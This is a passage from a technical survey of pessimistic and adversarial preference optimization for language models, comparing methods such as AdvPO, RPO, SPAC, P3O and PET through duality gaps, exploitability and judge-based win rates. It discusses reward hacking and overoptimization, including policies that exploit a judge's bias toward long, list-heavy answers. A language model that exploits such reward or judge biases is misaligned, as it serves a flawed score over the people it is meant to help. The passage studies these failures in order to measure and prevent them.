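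The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong, for example if annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a growing body of work that avoids this assumption by letting two policies compete directly on pairwise preferences. A set of general preference functions is less likely to exclude the true one, but it weakens the guarantees of pessimism. Gupta and colleagues point out that, because such preferences can be circular, the obvious pessimistic methods may fail to match even policies whose responses the data cover well. They therefore restrict the opposing policy to responses that the data support.

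### When the set is too wide

At the other extreme, a zero gap may mean that nothing has been learned. Suppose a reward gives every response to a prompt the same score. It then assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome of a comparison, so its average data loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the loss threshold for $C$ is at least that high, $C$ contains this reward. Suppose also that the reference policy is both the baseline and the policy paired with this reward. No policy can earn more than 0 under the constant reward, and the reference policy earns 0 under every reward, so the gap is zero before training begins.

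A developer can rule this case out by checking that the threshold is below 0.693, but noisier data allow less slack. With 30% of labels flipped, no reward can have an expected loss below 0.611, so a slack of 0.082 is enough to admit the constant reward. Theory prescribes a far smaller slack, about 0.0002 in the earlier example with 50,000 comparisons. A tuned penalty weight does not set the slack, so it does not ensure that the constant reward is excluded. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which sets up a similar game between policy and reward, warns that simply adding the data loss without a multiplier does not guarantee efficient use of the data.

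Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in choosing the radius of their ellipsoid. A large radius probably covers the true reward but can make learning too pessimistic, while a small one may miss it and send the policy in the wrong direction. When Xu and colleagues added a KL penalty to training on an already pessimistic reward, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 40.8% to 36.0%, possibly because the training had become too cautious.

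### When the data miss a better policy

Even a well-chosen set protects only against comparators that the data cover. Take the dataset with one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$, and let the policy always answer $a$. With $\beta = 0$ and the same policy as baseline, the policy's worst-case payoff is 0, and a frozen reward that ranks $a$ highest gives a gap of zero. If the unseen response $c$ has true reward $R$ and $a$ has only $R/2$, always answering $c$ would be better by $R/2$. The bound still holds because the worst case for $c$ is $-R$, which makes its uncertainty $1.5R$.

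Pessimism causes this loss, but it also protects against what *Sail into the Headwind* calls Type I reward hacking, where poorly covered, inferior responses look good because of statistical error. A developer cannot tell from a small gap which of the two situations applies to $c$, and can find out only by collecting new comparisons.

Liu and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient that compares how wrong a reward can be about the comparator's advantage over the baseline with how wrong the same reward is on the dataset's comparisons. Their theorem uses this coefficient to give an explicit bound on the loss in true reward, but the constants are very large. With 60,000 comparisons, rewards between 0 and 5, a coverage coefficient of 1 and a 95% confidence level, the bound is about 193 even for a reward class no richer than a single function, while the loss can never exceed 5. The theorem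 explains how the loss shrinks with more data, but a developer cannot use it to certify a particular model.

For a specific comparator, such as last month's model, a direct search is more useful. The developer looks for the reward in $C$ that maximises

$$J(\pi,r) - J(\hat\pi,r),$$

using the same fine-tuning procedure as for the worst-case reward, with the comparator in place of the baseline. If the true reward is in $C$, the maximum bounds the loss against that comparator and no gap is needed. An incomplete search makes this number too low as well. The duality gap is worth its extra cost when the developer wants to know whether some policy that nobody has trained yet has a better worst case.

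### Good policies with large gaps

The policy $p = 0.7$ from the two-response game has a large gap and is highly exploitable. If the true value is $\theta = 0.7$, the best possible policy answers $a$ with probability 0.690 and earns 0.539, and $p = 0.7$ earns only 0.0001 less. The pessimistic policy, which chooses each response with equal probability and has no exploitability, earns 0.500. People who compared the pessimistic policy with $p = 0.7$ would rightly prefer $p = 0.7$, although it is exploitable.

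The exploitable policy did well by luck, since the data did not show whether $a$ or $b$ was better. If $\theta$ had been 0.3, it would have earned 0.379. Exploitability measures this risk before the developer knows which is better, so an exploitable policy can still receive a high human rating afterwards.

The results of Xu and colleagues may be similar. Ordinary PPO with a well-chosen KL penalty won 40.2% of comparisons with human summaries, and PPO on the pessimistic reward without a penalty won 40.8%. The ordinary run had no adversary, so there is no reason to expect its gap to be small, yet its summaries were about as good by this measure. In a direct comparison between the two, the pessimistic policy won 57.2% of the time, which suggests a modest advantage that the comparison with human summaries does not show.

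### What reward–policy systems report

Five projects have trained language models with some form of adversarial reward or preference model. All except AdvPO compare their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The last column lists each paper's evidence on whether training worked as intended.

| System | How the players update | Main result | Evidence about the optimisation |
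|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO (Zhang and colleagues) | A formula gives the worst-case reward for the policy's PPO updates | Beat ordinary PPO 75% to 18% on summaries and 31% to 20% on dialogues; the rest were ties | Uncertainty about the policy's responses stays stable |
| RPO (Liu and colleagues) | One loss trains the policy, which also defines the reward | Beat DPO 56% to 44% and 54% to 46% on two model series | Preferred responses stay more likely than under DPO |
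| SPAC (Ji and colleagues) | Three rounds, each with one loss for policy and critic | Averaged 64.5 on six benchmarks, against 62.0 for DPO and 60.1 before training | Loss near zero and little further gain in round three |
| P3O and PRPO (Gupta and colleagues) | Gradient ascent–descent | Beat the other methods in direct comparisons, with one exception | Quality does not fall with further training |
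| PET (Xu and colleagues) | Reward trains against best-of-64 sampling, then PPO trains on the frozen reward | Won 40.8% against human summaries, or 7.2% with the ordinary reward, both without a KL penalty | Data loss as low as that of the ordinary reward |

The RPO paper, the PET paper, and the text and tables of the AdvPO paper report no duality gap, best-response value or worst-case payoff for their final models.

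The missing measurement differs between systems. AdvPO recomputes the worst-case reward as the policy changes, so the reward-side gap within its last-layer set should be close to zero, but how much another policy could gain remains unmeasured. In RPO, the reward follows from the policy, so the whole gap is on the reward side. RPO's higher probability of preferred responses is also weaker evidence against overoptimization than it looks, because its loss contains a term that directly raises that probability.

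For PET, both sides of the gap are unknown. Its adversary trained against best-of-64 sampling, which can diverge from the base model by at most $\ln 64 = 4.2$. The final PPO policy has a divergence of 114 from the reference policy, so the adversary never trained against anything like it, and the policy's worst-case reward may be quite different from the frozen one. The last PPO run already searches for a best response to the frozen reward, so its average reward on new responses would give a lower bound on the best-response value with almost no extra computation.

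The near-zero loss in SPAC is poor evidence of convergence. SPAC's practical loss is the sum of two log-sigmoid terms, each of which equals $\ln 2$ when the new policy is identical to the previous one, so with the weight of 1 that Ji and colleagues used, the loss would then be about 1.39. A loss near zero means the update still changed the policy substantially. The benchmark average, which rose only from 64.35 to 64.47 in the last round, is better evidence that the model was no longer improving.

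In P3O, even an exact gap for the training objective would not be enough to measure how exploitable the policy is, and a developer would have to go back to the original objective. Gupta and colleagues replace an intractable term in that objective with an upper bound, and they note that maximising the two is not equivalent. The game also changes during training, because the policy's opponent is a moving average of its own earlier versions.

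### Why judges do not settle the matter

The argument that none of these measurements is needed is mostly right if the only decision is which of two finished models to deploy. Held-out judgements by people or a stronger model measure quality directly, without a confidence set. They can expose a policy that is optimal for the wrong set, which the gap cannot. They also show that the policy with $p = 0.7$ is good when $\theta$ is 0.7.

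But a judge can have the same bias as the reward model, and it will then rate highly the replies that exploit that bias. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, the exception in the table was Nash-EMA, a method without pessimism, on the task of writing helpful replies. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, favored long answers full of lists, as did the preference model used in training. Nash-EMA's replies were about 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. When the judge had to look for answers that were both helpful and concise, the win rates of P3O and PRPO against Nash-EMA rose dramatically.

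Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the order of two answers, so they asked it twice and gave inconsistent cases and ties to three people. This is careful but expensive, so they used only 100 prompts for summaries and 200 for dialogues. Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on 150 examples per model series. At that sample size, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a 56% win rate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Their benchmark scores show the same advantage, which makes it more credible, but those differences are also small.

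Win rates also do not show why a method failed. Liu and colleagues found that RPO beats DPO, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite when they used RPO's published code on a one-billion-parameter model. RPO won 34.0% of comparisons against human summaries and DPO won 38.8%, and the order was the same with a second random seed. RPO's training may have stopped far from the solution of its game, which better optimisation could fix, or it may have solved the game well with a penalty weight that was wrong for this dataset. The win rates are consistent with both explanations. A reward-side estimate for the RPO model could help distinguish them. A large value would prove that the policy was not the solution. A small value, if backed by an upper bound, would suggest that the problem was the weight, the baseline or the data.

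AdvPO's ablations show how much those design choices can matter. On summaries, AdvPO beat a version without reference responses by 74% to 17%, about the same margin as over ordinary PPO. Against PPO with reference responses, the margin was only 55% to 39%. The reference responses, which serve as the baseline in the payoff, may therefore account for much of the gain. Without a gap for each version, we cannot tell whether the baseline defined a better game or made the same optimiser more successful. Choosing the radius by validation reward has the same problem, since the chosen radius may be the one whose game was easiest to solve.

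These causes can also be separated without the gap. Gupta and colleagues did this in a game with three responses by searching exhaustively over policies, opponents and preference functions. This rules out failed optimisation, so differences between the resulting policies come from the objectives and the data. They varied how often the data contained the third response, from never to 20% of the time, and measured the lowest rate at which each policy was preferred to any covered response. When the third response was poor, their restricted objective did consistently well, especially if the response was rare in the data. When it was good, even a little data could be enough for a method without pessimism to do well.

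For a language model, repeating the run with another random seed is a partial check that takes less compute. On a film-review task, PET scored 98.3 with one seed, above DPO's 95.0. Its average over two seeds was 96.1, so the second run scored about 93.9, below DPO. If both runs used the same comparisons, they also had the same confidence set, and the difference must come from the optimisation or from noise in the evaluation. Agreement between seeds would have been less informative, because two runs can stall at the same distance from the solution.
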